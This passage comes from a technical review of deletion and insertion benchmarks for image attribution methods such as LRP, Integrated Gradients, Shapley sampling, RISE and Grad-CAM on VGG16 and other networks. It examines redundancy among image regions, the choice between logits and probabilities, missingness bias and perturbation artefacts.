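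A benchmark that stopped early would therefore have put Integrated Gradients first. The size of the removed region probably also affects the ranking. The review removed individual pixels, which lets a method pick out scattered sensitive points. Chormai and colleagues removed 16×16 patches, and summing scores over the 256 pixels in a patch hides such points. The two papers also ran Integrated Gradients differently. The review took five steps from each of five random starting points close to zero, while Chormai and colleagues took ten steps from a uniform grey image.

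In the review, LRP did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues attribute this to VGG16's more explicit structure, in which ordinary pooling layers shrink the image, whereas ResNet-50 uses convolutions that skip positions. If they are right, LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients is partly due to VGG16's architecture.

### Methods that resemble the test

Shapley value sampling had the best score in both VGG16 columns of Chormai and colleagues' table. To compute the Shapley values, they divided each image into the same grid of 16×16 patches that the benchmark later removes, and averaged each patch's effect over 25 random orders. This is close to running the benchmark 25 times in random order and recording which patches caused the largest drops, except that the Shapley computation fills patches with grey and the benchmark inpaints them.

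Shapley sampling also needs far more computation than LRP. With 196 patches and 25 orders, it takes about 4,900 network runs per image, while LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. For this reason, Chormai and colleagues scored Shapley sampling on only 10% of their 5,000 images. Its largest error bar is 0.13, so its lead over LRP of 0.87 with the torchvision weights looks reliable. Its lead of 0.27 with the NetDissect weights is less certain, and Chormai and colleagues describe the two methods as roughly on par there. In their main experiments, which covered 50 classes, a variant of Shapley sampling that goes through an intermediate layer tied with LRP on those weights, at 4.98 each. On a third, newer network, NFNet-F0, LRP was slightly ahead.

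RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed together with the deletion and insertion scores, also works by hiding parts of the image. It runs the network on randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores on both networks, beating Grad-CAM even though Grad-CAM uses the network's internals and RISE uses only its output.

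The winning methods may score well because interfering with a network is a good way to find out what it uses, or because they resemble the benchmark. The published results can't separate these explanations, since every one of these scores comes from a test that hides parts of the image. But resemblance alone isn't enough for a high score. When Schulz and colleagues removed 8×8 tiles, the map from occluding 8×8 patches did worse than every other method except the signed gradient. As in the four-patch example, hiding one patch can change little when others make up for it. Shapley sampling and RISE avoid this problem by hiding many parts at once.

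### What recurs, and who wins

A few orderings hold across the designs. Random removal comes last in every comparison that reports it, except for the near-tie with the signed gradient. Simple uses of the gradient do poorly when scores cover the whole perturbation curve. Saliency is near the bottom in Schulz and colleagues' results, and gradient times input is the weakest attribution method in Chormai and colleagues' results. LRP beats Integrated Gradients over the full removal process if it uses a better rule than its basic one.

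Most other claims about the VGG16 ranking each depend on a single paper. Of these five comparisons, only the one by Schulz and colleagues places Grad-CAM above LRP and Integrated Gradients, and only the one by Chormai and colleagues includes Shapley sampling. None of the five includes both IBA and RISE, each of which ranked first in its own paper.

Three of the five papers propose a new attribution method, and in all three the new method comes first on VGG16: PatternAttribution in 2017, RISE in 2018 and IBA in 2020. This can happen without cheating, because researchers are more likely to publish a method that wins, know their own method best, and decide which competitors to include and how to run them. First place in the paper that introduces a method is therefore weak evidence. Of the three winners, only PatternAttribution reappears in one of the later comparisons, where it ranked in the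 middle.

In the other two papers, by contrast, LRP does not win outright on VGG16, even though both have authors who helped to invent it. Chormai and colleagues also took their LRP settings for VGG16 from earlier work. They did use the benchmark to search for a good γ for NFNet-F0, but they chose a value that scored 3.64 over one with a better score of 3.54, because the latter gave noisier heatmaps.

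That paper proposes a technique that keeps only the most relevant direction in an intermediate layer. It reports that the technique performs best in every setting, which is true if the competitors are other ways of choosing a direction. Compared with leaving the layer unchanged, the results are mixed. The technique improved LRP's score from 5.97 to 5.36 with the torchvision weights, but worsened Shapley sampling's from 5.30 to 5.75.

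More recent papers still use VGG16, but they don't share a standard test or set of competing methods. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), which includes VGG16 among its networks, treats insertion as the main score and deletion as secondary, arguing that a network's sensitivity to adversarial changes can make deletion misleading. *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-Label Distillation* (2024) uses both scores on VGG16 and ResNet-50. It compares its method with eight others, including RISE, Grad-CAM and occlusion, but not LRP, Integrated Gradients or IBA.

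*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares a new family of methods with ten existing ones on a pretrained VGG16, using 566 test images from 50 classes and another 50 images for validation. Separate validation images make it possible to choose settings without using the test images, which would have helped with IBA. They don't ensure that every method is tuned equally, and most of the existing methods run with a software library's default settings. LRP is run with γ = 0.25, a different version from those in the earlier comparisons. The ten existing methods don't include PatternAttribution, RISE, IBA or Shapley value sampling, the four that came first in the earlier VGG16 comparisons.

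## Is a drop in the classification score the right criterion?

Each of these rankings treats the ordering that lowers the score fastest as the best explanation. But removing patches makes an image look unnatural, which can lower the score by itself. Even if every altered image looked like an ordinary photograph, there would be reasons to doubt that a drop in the score measures the quality of an explanation.

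### When more than one region is enough

Photographs often contain more evidence than a network needs. Shitole, Li and colleagues (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020) measured this on a VGG network with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They divided each image into a 7×7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence with the rest of the image blacked out or blurred. For about 80% of the images, ten or fewer of the 49 patches were enough.

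Some images contain several such sets with no patch in common, but two summaries in the paper disagree on how often this happens. For the widest search, one gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image. The other gives a single set for 79% of images and two or more for 18%, which implies an average of about 1.2. Even if the second summary is right, the problem affects a sizeable minority of images.

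The four-patch example showed that removing one of two interchangeable patches changes nothing. With whole regions, the result depends even more on the path of removal. Suppose that five patches show a bird's head, five show its wing, and the network keeps its full score as long as either the whole head or the whole wing is visible. Here is how many removals it takes for the score to collapse under three orderings:

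| Importance ordering | MoRF (fewer is better) | LeRF (more is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All head patches, then all wing patches | 6 | 6 |
| Head and wing patches in turn | 2 | 2 |
| One head, one wing, the other four head, the other four wing | 2 | 5 |

MoRF removal favors an ordering that damages every sufficient region at once, with one patch from the head and one from the wing at the top. LeRF removal favors an ordering that keeps one sufficient region complete for as long as possible. Each ordering is the best possible under one test and the worst possible under the other. Both have zero area between their MoRF and LeRF curves, which is also what a random ordering gets on average.

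The third ordering has the largest area between the curves, but it is a strange explanation. It puts one wing patch second and the other four last, although all five play the same role. Shapley values would give all ten patches equal credit, so their order would be random. Shapley values would still score better on the benchmark for ranking these ten above any irrelevant patches, but not for giving them equal credit.

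LeRF tests sufficiency only if it removes enough of the image. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) describe MoRF as a test of the high end of the map and LeRF as a test of the low end. They remove at most 15% of the pixels, so their LeRF score shows whether the network can do without the lowest-ranked 15%, not whether the top patches alone are enough. By contrast, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency for text by keeping only 5% to 50% of the input.

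A time-series forecasting experiment supports redundancy as a reason for occlusion's low rank on VGG16. *TempShap* (2026) constructed a case where two input features are equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one feature at a time credited the pair with only about half of what the forecast lost when both were missing. In deletion tests, a Shapley-type ranking consistently beat the one-at-a-time ranking over 27 runs. The two methods gave indistinguishable results when the features were only weakly correlated.

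Attribution maps are themselves part of the problem, because one number per pixel can't express that either the head or the wing is sufficient. Shitole and colleagues showed people two partly covered versions of an image and asked which the network would score higher. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later overview of this work, heatmaps from Grad-CAM and another method did not help significantly on images with several sufficient regions. Diagrams that showed the different regions raised accuracy from an average of 57% to 86%. On such images, even the map that ranks best in a benchmark may not give the user a good explanation.

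### Probability or logit

The drop also depends on which output the benchmark records. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the probability of one class depends on the logits of all of them. Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and we remove each of three patches in turn, restoring it before removing the next:

| Image | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
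|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| Without patch 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Without patch 2 | 12 | 13 | 0.269 |
| Without patch 3 | 7 | −1 | 0.9997 |

Patch 2 is the most important by the drop in probability, followed by patch 1 and then patch 3. The drop in A's logit gives the reverse order.

Patch 2 contains evidence against B. Removing it leaves A's logit unchanged but raises B's, so A's probability falls. The patch is therefore important for explaining why the network chose A over B, but not for explaining A's logit.

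Patch 3 supports both classes equally, as fur might when the choice is between two breeds of dog. Removing it lowers A's logit the most but doesn't affect the decision. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack based on this property. The attack adds the same amount to every logit, and that amount depends on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. The probabilities don't change, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits become badly distorted. A deletion test that records logits has a similar weakness, because it counts a drop shared by all classes as damage.

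Removing patch 1 lowers A's logit by a third but its probability by less than two percentage points, because the probability is saturated. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), a factor that *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) derives for gradients that pass through a softmax. The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.0003 at 0.9997. On a confidently classified image, the probability curve is therefore nearly flat at first, and a map gets little credit for the patches removed there, however much evidence they contain.

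In this example, the difference between the two logits avoids both problems. It falls by 4, 9 and 0 for the three patches, which shows a clear effect for patch 1 and none for patch 3. Published tests generally record either the logit or the probability instead, and the choice varies. Gevaert and colleagues use logits. So does *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024), on the grounds that a softmax score depends on the scores of other classes. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) uses probabilities. Kindermans and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues both recorded probabilities on VGG16, so saturation affects both rankings.

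The benchmark must also track the class that the map explains, which can reasonably be either the predicted or the labelled class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, measured an accuracy of 72.2% for VGG16 on the ImageNet validation set, so the two classes differ on more than a quarter of the images. Suppose that the network predicts A in the example but the correct label is B. Removing patch 2 lowers the probability of A from 0.9997 to 0.269 and raises that of B from 0.0003 to 0.731. A map that explains A and ranks patch 2 first would therefore do very well if the benchmark tracked A and very badly if it tracked B.

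Some versions of the test record accuracy instead of the classification score. Wang and Wang argue that this fails even for linear models, because the pixel that contributes most to one class may contribute just as much to another. Removing patch 3, for example, never changes the predicted class.

### Images that start with a higher score

A deletion curve starts at the unaltered image's score, so the area under the curve depends partly on that score. Two studies from 2026 encountered this problem, both with networks other than VGG16.

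Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, examined explanations for YOLOv8s, an object detector. The study used 300 detected pedestrians from each of two driving video datasets, PIE and JAAD, split equally between low, middle and high confidence. Florez-Zela cropped the image around each pedestrian, computed a map with D-RISE (a version of RISE for object detectors), and set the highest-ranked pixels to zero in 25 steps. The score was the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its box and the original one. A smaller area under the curve counted as better.

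Some correlation between the area under the curve and the detector's starting score is almost inevitable, because a curve that starts at 0.2 and then falls can't have a large area under it, however poor the map is. The rank correlation was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. EigenCAM, a method that doesn't use masking, showed a similar correlation of 0.74. From the least to the most confident third, the mean area rose from 0.083 to 0.200 on PIE and from 0.039 to 0.161 on JAAD, but this may not mean that explanations get worse as the detector becomes more confident.

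Florez-Zela therefore sorted the pedestrians into five bins by starting score and compared the two collections only within each bin. The area was still larger on PIE in the three middle bins, by 0.034 to 0.048, and these differences were statistically significant. The differences in the lowest and highest bins were not significant. This is a sensible correction, though pedestrians with the same starting score can still differ in other ways, such as their size or how much of them is hidden. Dividing each curve by its starting score would be simpler, but Florez-Zela found this unstable when the starting score was low.

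Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, reports a case where the starting score reversed a result. Deepfake detectors estimate the probability that a face image is fake. Biswas compared fakes from different image generators to test whether Grad-CAM maps are more faithful on fakes that a detector recognises well. The better the detector did on a generator's images, the closer its starting scores were to 1, with a correlation of 0.998. An initial analysis with deletion curves ranked the generators in the opposite order to every other measure in the study.

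Biswas replaced the deletion curve with a test that divides each image into an 8×8 grid and removes one patch at a time. The score is the rank correlation, over the 64 patches, between the importance Grad-CAM assigns to a patch and the change in the detector's fake probability when that patch is removed. Across 20 generators, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with the detector's ability to recognise the fakes.

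Using ranks deals with saturation here. In a detector with two outputs, the probability always increases with the difference between the logits, so saturation shrinks the drops without changing their order. But removing one patch at a time brings back the redundancy problem. Grad-CAM can also score low because the detector finds hardly any sign of forgery in an image, which leaves little evidence for any map to locate.

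The starting score matters less when researchers compare attribution methods on the same network and images, as in the VGG16 rankings, because every method begins from the same scores. Florez-Zela's comparison of D-RISE with EigenCAM on the same 600 pedestrians (mean areas of 0.112 and 0.350) is fairer in this respect than the comparison between confidence levels. The starting score matters more in comparisons between networks, datasets or classes. Schulz and colleagues' rescaling corrects for a network's average starting score, but not for differences between images.

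### Maps that differ only in their values

Sorting the attributions discards their sizes. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) took one map for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds, multiplied its values by different constants, and passed the results through a softmax. Larger constants concentrated the map on a smaller area but didn't change the order of the pixels. All the versions therefore had the same deletion and insertion scores, though they would give a viewer quite different ideas of how much of the picture mattered.

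Gomez and colleagues proposed additional measures that use the attribution values. Sparsity is the maximum of the map divided by its mean, after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Deletion correlation compares each region's attribution with the drop in the score when that region is removed, and insertion correlation compares it with the rise when the region is restored.

These measures can change the ranking. Gomez and colleagues tested five attribution methods on ResNet-50. RISE had the second-worst score on both deletion and insertion, but it had the best deletion correlation, at 0.57, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for the others. All five methods had slightly negative insertion correlations.

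A low deletion correlation is hard to interpret, however, because the drop at each step depends on what the test has already removed. In the bird example, the entire drop happens at one step, so no sensible attribution would match it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a different problem with value-based tests for language models. The test can remove different amounts of information for maps with different distributions of values, which makes the comparison unfair unless the test corrects for it.

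How much the missing values matter depends on what the map is for. An ordering is enough to find the most important region, but a claim that one region mattered twice as much as another needs more than an ordering, and a good deletion score doesn't support it. Gomez and colleagues leave open whether better-calibrated maps help users.

### Does the test favour methods that resemble it?

A more basic objection is that the test is circular. It defines an important patch as one whose removal lowers the score, and some attribution methods compute exactly that drop in score.

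The circularity is complete for tests that remove one feature at a time. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) shows that occlusion always gets the best possible score if the test correlates attributions with the effects of single removals, as in the four-patch example. Biswas's test does this, so occlusion with the same 64 patches and replacement rule would always get a perfect score, and the test couldn't fairly compare occlusion with Grad-CAM. This isn't a problem for Biswas's use of the test, which was only to compare Grad-CAM's maps across generators.

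Cumulative removal has no such simple winner, but it is possible to search for a good ordering directly. Zhou and Shah did this for a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences averaging 19 words. Their search built up orderings one word at a time and kept the 100 most promising at each step. They scored the results by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all numbers of removed words, which is the same as the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves:

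| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.006 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both change many words at once, as the test does. Occlusion changes one word at a time and scores slightly below Integrated Gradients, which does not remove words. As on VGG16, the cumulative test therefore seems to favour methods that account for the effect of removing several inputs together, rather than perturbation methods in general.

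Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts the score as a measure of quality would use a method other than the search. One reason might be that the search exploits quirks of the score or the network. They found no strong evidence of this, and on average the search also did well on several other measures. But their experiments used short sentences, which offer a search far fewer combinations to exploit than an image does.

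Tuning a method on the benchmark, as Schulz and colleagues did with IBA, is a milder version of the same problem. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes a similar criticism of GreedyAS, an attribution method that optimises a robustness measure introduced in the same paper as the method, and so can be expected to score best on it.

For some questions, the effect of removal is exactly what the user of a faithful explanation wants to know. Someone who asks whether a classifier would still recognise a train without the rails is asking about removal, so a method can legitimately answer by removing the rails. The benchmark can then show how closely a fast method such as LRP approximates a calculation that needs much more compute. But a high score for Shapley sampling is then mostly a check that the calculation worked, not independent evidence that Shapley values explain the network better.

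The reply is less convincing when the user has a different question. Wang and Wang illustrate this with a linear model, in which the score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Suppose two pixels have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 1 and 10. They contribute 3 and 10 to the score, so setting the second pixel to zero causes the larger drop. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher, because a small change to it has three times the effect. Both rankings are correct, but the deletion test penalises the gradient. Wang and Wang conclude that the test is appropriate only for methods whose attributions are meant to be additive contributions to the score. If so, the saliency map's low rank on VGG16 shows that it is a poor guide to the effects of removal, but not that it measures sensitivity badly.

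A disagreement with another standard does not show that the deletion test is wrong. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found that maps with a theoretical property the paper treats as desirable did not always get better deletion scores. It concludes only that the two criteria disagree, because showing that the deletion test had failed would require independent ground truth.

The reply also assumes that each patch has a single removal effect. In the bird example, removing part of the head has no effect if the wing is intact but destroys the classification if it isn't. A user who wants to measure "the effect of removal" has to decide which effect matters before choosing a benchmark.

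## Does the score drop because evidence is gone or because the image looks unnatural?

VGG16 needs a value for every pixel, so a perturbation benchmark has to fill any patch it removes. The altered image then lacks the patch's original content and also contains a black square or a block of noise. The benchmark counts the whole drop in the score as an effect of the missing content.

The objection to this is distribution shift. VGG16 was trained to classify whole photographs, and nothing in that training determines how it should respond to photographs with holes in them. The score may fall because the evidence is gone, but it may also fall because the edges of the holes activate filters that favour other classes or disturb filters that were responding to the intact parts of the picture. These causes can't be distinguished from the lower score alone.

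Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised this objection early, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients. They worried less about linear models, where removing one feature can't cause strange interactions with the others. For deep networks, they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish artefacts of the perturbation from a misbehaving network or a misbehaving attribution method, so they justified their own method with axioms. Supporters of the test accept the concern too. Samek, who led the 2015 work on region perturbation, co-wrote *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), which warns that altered images outside the training distribution can make comparisons between methods misleading.

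### Blanked patches push predictions towards particular classes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) directly measured this effect, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16×16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet validation images and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each image blacked out at random, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network seems to be classifying the pattern of squares.

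By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This is weaker evidence, because some of those patches may have mattered. The order came from a saliency map, and saliency maps rank near the bottom of the VGG16 comparison by Schulz and colleagues. But the skew towards a few classes appeared in every removal order, including the random one.

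Jain and colleagues found similar results for several other convolutional networks, including a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation. Filling the patches with the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel made little difference. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also removes less evidence, since people can still roughly identify a fully blurred image. Very large patches also reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

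Vision transformers can avoid filler altogether. They convert each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position, and their later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can remove a patch by leaving out its token. VGG16 can't do this because its filters slide over a complete grid. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The architecture accounts for part of this improvement, since the same transformer also showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, although dropping tokens worked better still.

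Transformers that receive black patches aren't immune, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer on brain scans and found that black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on altered and on unaltered images:

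bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of unaltered images that the network assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of altered ones. The bias is zero if the shares don't change, and 0.19 if the network classifies half of the unaltered scans as healthy but 80% of the altered ones.

Some of this shift could be legitimate, since a scan whose tumour is hidden should look healthier. But the shift persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely. The bias also depended strongly on how much of the image was missing, which matters for benchmarks that remove pixels until the whole image is gone.

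Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by adjusting only the network's outputs. They replaced the logits z with Wz + b and chose W and b so that the adjusted predictions on altered images matched the original predictions on unaltered ones. This suggests that part of the artefact is a systematic bias towards certain classes, which a linear correction can undo. The correction may leave other artefacts that the bias measure can't detect, because it compares only overall class frequencies. For example, a network that misclassified equal numbers of tumour scans as healthy and healthy scans as tumours would have a bias of zero.

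### Scattered pixels and solid regions on VGG16

A bias towards predicting "crossword puzzle" wouldn't affect a ranking if it lowered the score equally for every attribution method. Wang and Wang tested VGG16 on the ImageNet validation set and found signs that some methods benefit from this bias more than others.

One experiment compared six attribution methods with uniformly random removal. It removed single pixels, highest-ranked first, and replaced them with zeros in one run and random noise in another. In both runs, random removal initially lowered the correct class's score quickly compared with map-guided removal, and faster than Grad-CAM did. This advantage shrank as more pixels were removed. If a faster drop means a better explanation, as the benchmark assumes, a random map would explain VGG16 better than Grad-CAM does.

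The six methods also split into two groups. The gradient, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation always outperform Grad-CAM, excitation backpropagation (which also passes a signal backwards through the network) and a linear approximation. The highest-ranked pixels are isolated in the first group, much as they are in a random ordering, but form solid regions in the second.

These results differ from earlier results on the same architecture. Random removal came last, or tied for last, in the tests by Kindermans, Schulz, Chormai and their colleagues, all of which removed patches. Schulz and colleagues also ranked Grad-CAM above Guided Backpropagation and saliency. They averaged over both removal directions, which Wang and Wang did not. That may contribute to the difference, but the size of the removed pieces probably explains much of it.

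VGG16's first layer applies 3×3 filters, so deleting 9,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels at random (about 18%) puts at least one deleted pixel in about 83% of the filter windows. Deleting about as many pixels in one 95×95 square leaves 81% of the windows untouched, and only 1.5% contain both deleted and intact pixels. Yet the random deletion probably removes less information, because the neighbours of an isolated pixel usually have nearly the same colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that random removal might itself add information that confuses the network.

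Random removal differs from Grad-CAM's order both in where it removes pixels and in how scattered they are. To separate the two factors, Wang and Wang deleted n pixels in random order from the N that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with N ranging from 15,000 to 30,000, or about 30% to 60% of the image. The deleted pixels then lie within Grad-CAM's region but are scattered until n gets close to N. On average, a fraction n/N of them are also among Grad-CAM's top n, so if 10,000 pixels are deleted from a region of 20,000, half of them are pixels that Grad-CAM's order would also have deleted by then.

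This mixture lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random removal. Scattering the deletions seems to matter, because the mixture beat Grad-CAM's order despite deleting pixels that Grad-CAM ranked as less important. Location seems to matter too, because fully random removal is also scattered but ignores the map.

The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the region was gone, which fits the idea that scattering the deletions causes the score drop. If a fraction p of the region is deleted at random, the chance that exactly one of two neighbouring pixels is deleted is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. But this is only weak support, because the two orders start from the same image and end with the same region deleted, so the gap between them has to peak somewhere in between.

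Wang and Wang conclude that isolation and location both contribute greatly to the drop, but they don't say how much each explains. Their experiment can't separate the two because, as they acknowledge, changing how scattered the pixels are also changes which pixels are deleted. Some of the scattering effect may itself be a loss of evidence, because scattered deletion damages every part of the object from the start. As in the earlier bird example, the classification fails soonest when every sufficient region is damaged at once.

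### Small changes that add up

Scattered deletions may also lower the score in the same way as adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to alter a network's output. For small changes δᵢ to the pixels, the class logit changes by approximately Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. Suppose each of 10,000 pixel changes moves the logit up or down by 0.001. The total change is typically about 0.1 if the directions are random, because most of the effects cancel, but it is 10 if all the effects are in the same direction.

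Wang and Wang show how strongly such coordinated changes can affect a network's output, though their study had a different purpose. They started with an untrained VGG16, which classified 0.1% of the validation images correctly. They then adjusted the images in 30 small steps, each in the direction that favoured the correct class. Afterwards, the same untrained network classified 99.96% of the images correctly. Small changes spread over the whole image had determined the output almost completely, even though people couldn't see any change in the evidence.

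Deleting pixels is cruder than an adversarial attack, because it makes large changes to a few pixels and no one optimises the replacement values to fool the network. But choosing pixels by importance can have some of the same effect. Setting pixel i to zero changes the logit by approximately −gᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and gᵢ is the logit's gradient with respect to it. Gradient times input ranks pixels by gᵢxᵢ, so its top pixels are those whose individual deletion should lower the score most. If they are scattered, the picture may still look nearly intact after they are deleted. This may be why the dog photograph in the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues lost most of its score so early under Integrated Gradients.

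Sensitivity to adversarial changes probably isn't the whole problem. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations and still found missingness bias.

### Is the comparison fair if every method faces the same replacement rule?

There is a reasonable defence of the benchmark. A ranking only requires the differences between methods to be right, and every method faces the same images, the same network and the same filler. Let the average drop for a method be E + A, where E is the part due to lost evidence and A is the part due to artefacts. The difference between methods 1 and 2 is then

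(E₁ − E₂) + (A₁ − A₂).

If A, the part of the drop caused by the image looking unnatural, depends only on the replacement rule and the number of pixels removed, it is the same for both methods and cancels out when their drops are compared. The drops would overstate how much evidence was lost, but the ranking would be correct.

The results on VGG16 suggest that A also depends on the shape of the removed area, which differs between methods. Blücher and colleagues likewise argue that the filler alone does not describe how a benchmark removes features, because the size and shape of the removed regions also affect how reliable the network's output is. A benchmark can therefore treat two methods differently even when it uses the same replacement rule for both.

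Large patches of a fixed size reduce this problem. Here are three ways to remove 3,136 pixels:

| Removed area | Length of its border with the intact image, in pixels |
|---|---|
| One 56×56 square | 224 |
| 16 separate tiles of 14×14 | 896 |
| 3,136 separate pixels | 12,544 |

Border length only roughly indicates how large the artefacts will be. Still, the most scattered arrangement of single pixels has 56 times as much border as a solid square, compared with only four times for tiles. The defence is therefore much stronger for the tile-based rankings by Schulz and colleagues and by Chormai and colleagues than for deletion tests that remove single pixels.

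Removing patches in both orders, least relevant first (LeRF) and most relevant first (MoRF), also helps. The artefacts cancel in the area between the two curves if a method's lowest-ranked patches are as scattered as its highest-ranked ones. Wang and Wang used only the MoRF order, so their test did not offset the advantage of scattered methods.

Even in a fair comparison, large artefacts can hide the differences between attribution methods. Jain and colleagues tested four explanations on a ResNet-50 by blacking out the highest-ranked patches. Three came from LIME, run on the network itself, on a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and on a vision transformer. The fourth was random. The network's predictions changed at roughly the same rate for all four. When they ran the same kind of test on the transformer, dropping tokens instead of blacking out patches, the transformer's own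 explanation was clearly the best and the random one had little effect.

Jain and colleagues conclude that on ResNet-50 the damage from the black patches masked any differences in importance. But LIME also works by blanking patches, so its explanations of ResNet-50 may themselves have been little better than random. When they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different filler colours, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours only slightly more than random choices would. After they retrained the network on images with half the patches missing, an idea taken from ROAR, its own explanation did perform better. But retraining could have improved both the explanations and the test, so this result doesn't show which was at fault.

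The failure doesn't affect every method and network. On VGG16, most methods scored far above random in the tile-based test by Schulz and colleagues, so artefacts can't have hidden all the differences there. Artefacts may still have affected the order of methods with similar scores.

### A random baseline of matching shape

Arras and colleagues recommend that a perturbation test include a random ordering as a baseline. But uniformly random pixels are a poor baseline for Grad-CAM because the pixels deleted using its map form a solid region. A fairer baseline would remove an area of the same shape from a place unrelated to the map.

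Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, construct such a baseline by using one image's attribution map to choose which pixels to delete from another image. They also shift the map by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. The labelled object tends to be near the centre of ImageNet photographs, so an unshifted map would often still select pixels on the object.

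They use these displaced maps to limit how much of the fall artefacts could explain. Let F be the area above the accuracy curve for MoRF removal and U the same area for LeRF removal. Each has a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts, so F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A. The argument then has three steps:

1. A displaced map says nothing about which pixels matter in the new image. Removing its highest-ranked or its lowest-ranked pixels should therefore cost about the same amount of information. If F′ and U′ are the areas for displaced maps, F′ − U′ reflects only the difference in artefacts, which is approximately F_A − U_A.
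2. Losing information shouldn't raise the accuracy, so U_I is at least zero and U_A is at most U.
3. Together, these give F_A ≤ U + (F′ − U′).

For example, if F is 0.12, U is 0.02, F′ is 0.05 and U′ is 0.04, artefacts account for at most 0.03 of F, so lost information accounts for between 0.09 and 0.12. If the ranges for two methods don't overlap, artefacts can't explain the difference between them.

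Brocki and Chung applied a slightly more careful version of this bound to ResNet-50, replacing pixels with values from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They compared the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients. With up to 20% of the pixels removed, the bounds were small enough to rank the methods. All four beat random removal, and SmoothGrad did best. With up to 40% removed, SmoothGrad and its squared variant were too close to rank.

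This supports the defence, at least for that network and replacement rule. It contrasts with the VGG16 result, where random removal beat Grad-CAM early in the test. The choice of filler may partly explain the difference. In a smooth area, a blurred value is close to the original pixel, so replacing isolated pixels disrupts the image less than zeros or noise would.

The experiment doesn't test whether artefacts distort the hardest comparison, between scattered and solid deletions, because all four methods start from the gradient at the pixels and none produces a coarse map like Grad-CAM's. The bound also assumes that a displaced map causes as many artefacts as the original. Brocki and Chung consider this plausible because the artefacts, unlike adversarial perturbations, aren't tailored to a particular image. But an ordering based on the gradient is tailored to its image, so the effects of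 its deletions on the score can add up. A displaced map loses this property, so the bound could be too low if adversarial effects contribute much to the fall.

Displaced maps would still be a useful addition to a comparison on VGG16, because they would give each method a baseline with the same shape as its own maps, scattered for Guided Backpropagation and solid for Grad-CAM. If a method's score came mainly from the shape of its deletions, its displaced maps would score almost as well. The defence is most convincing when the benchmark removes large tiles of a fixed size and each method clearly beats its own displaced maps.

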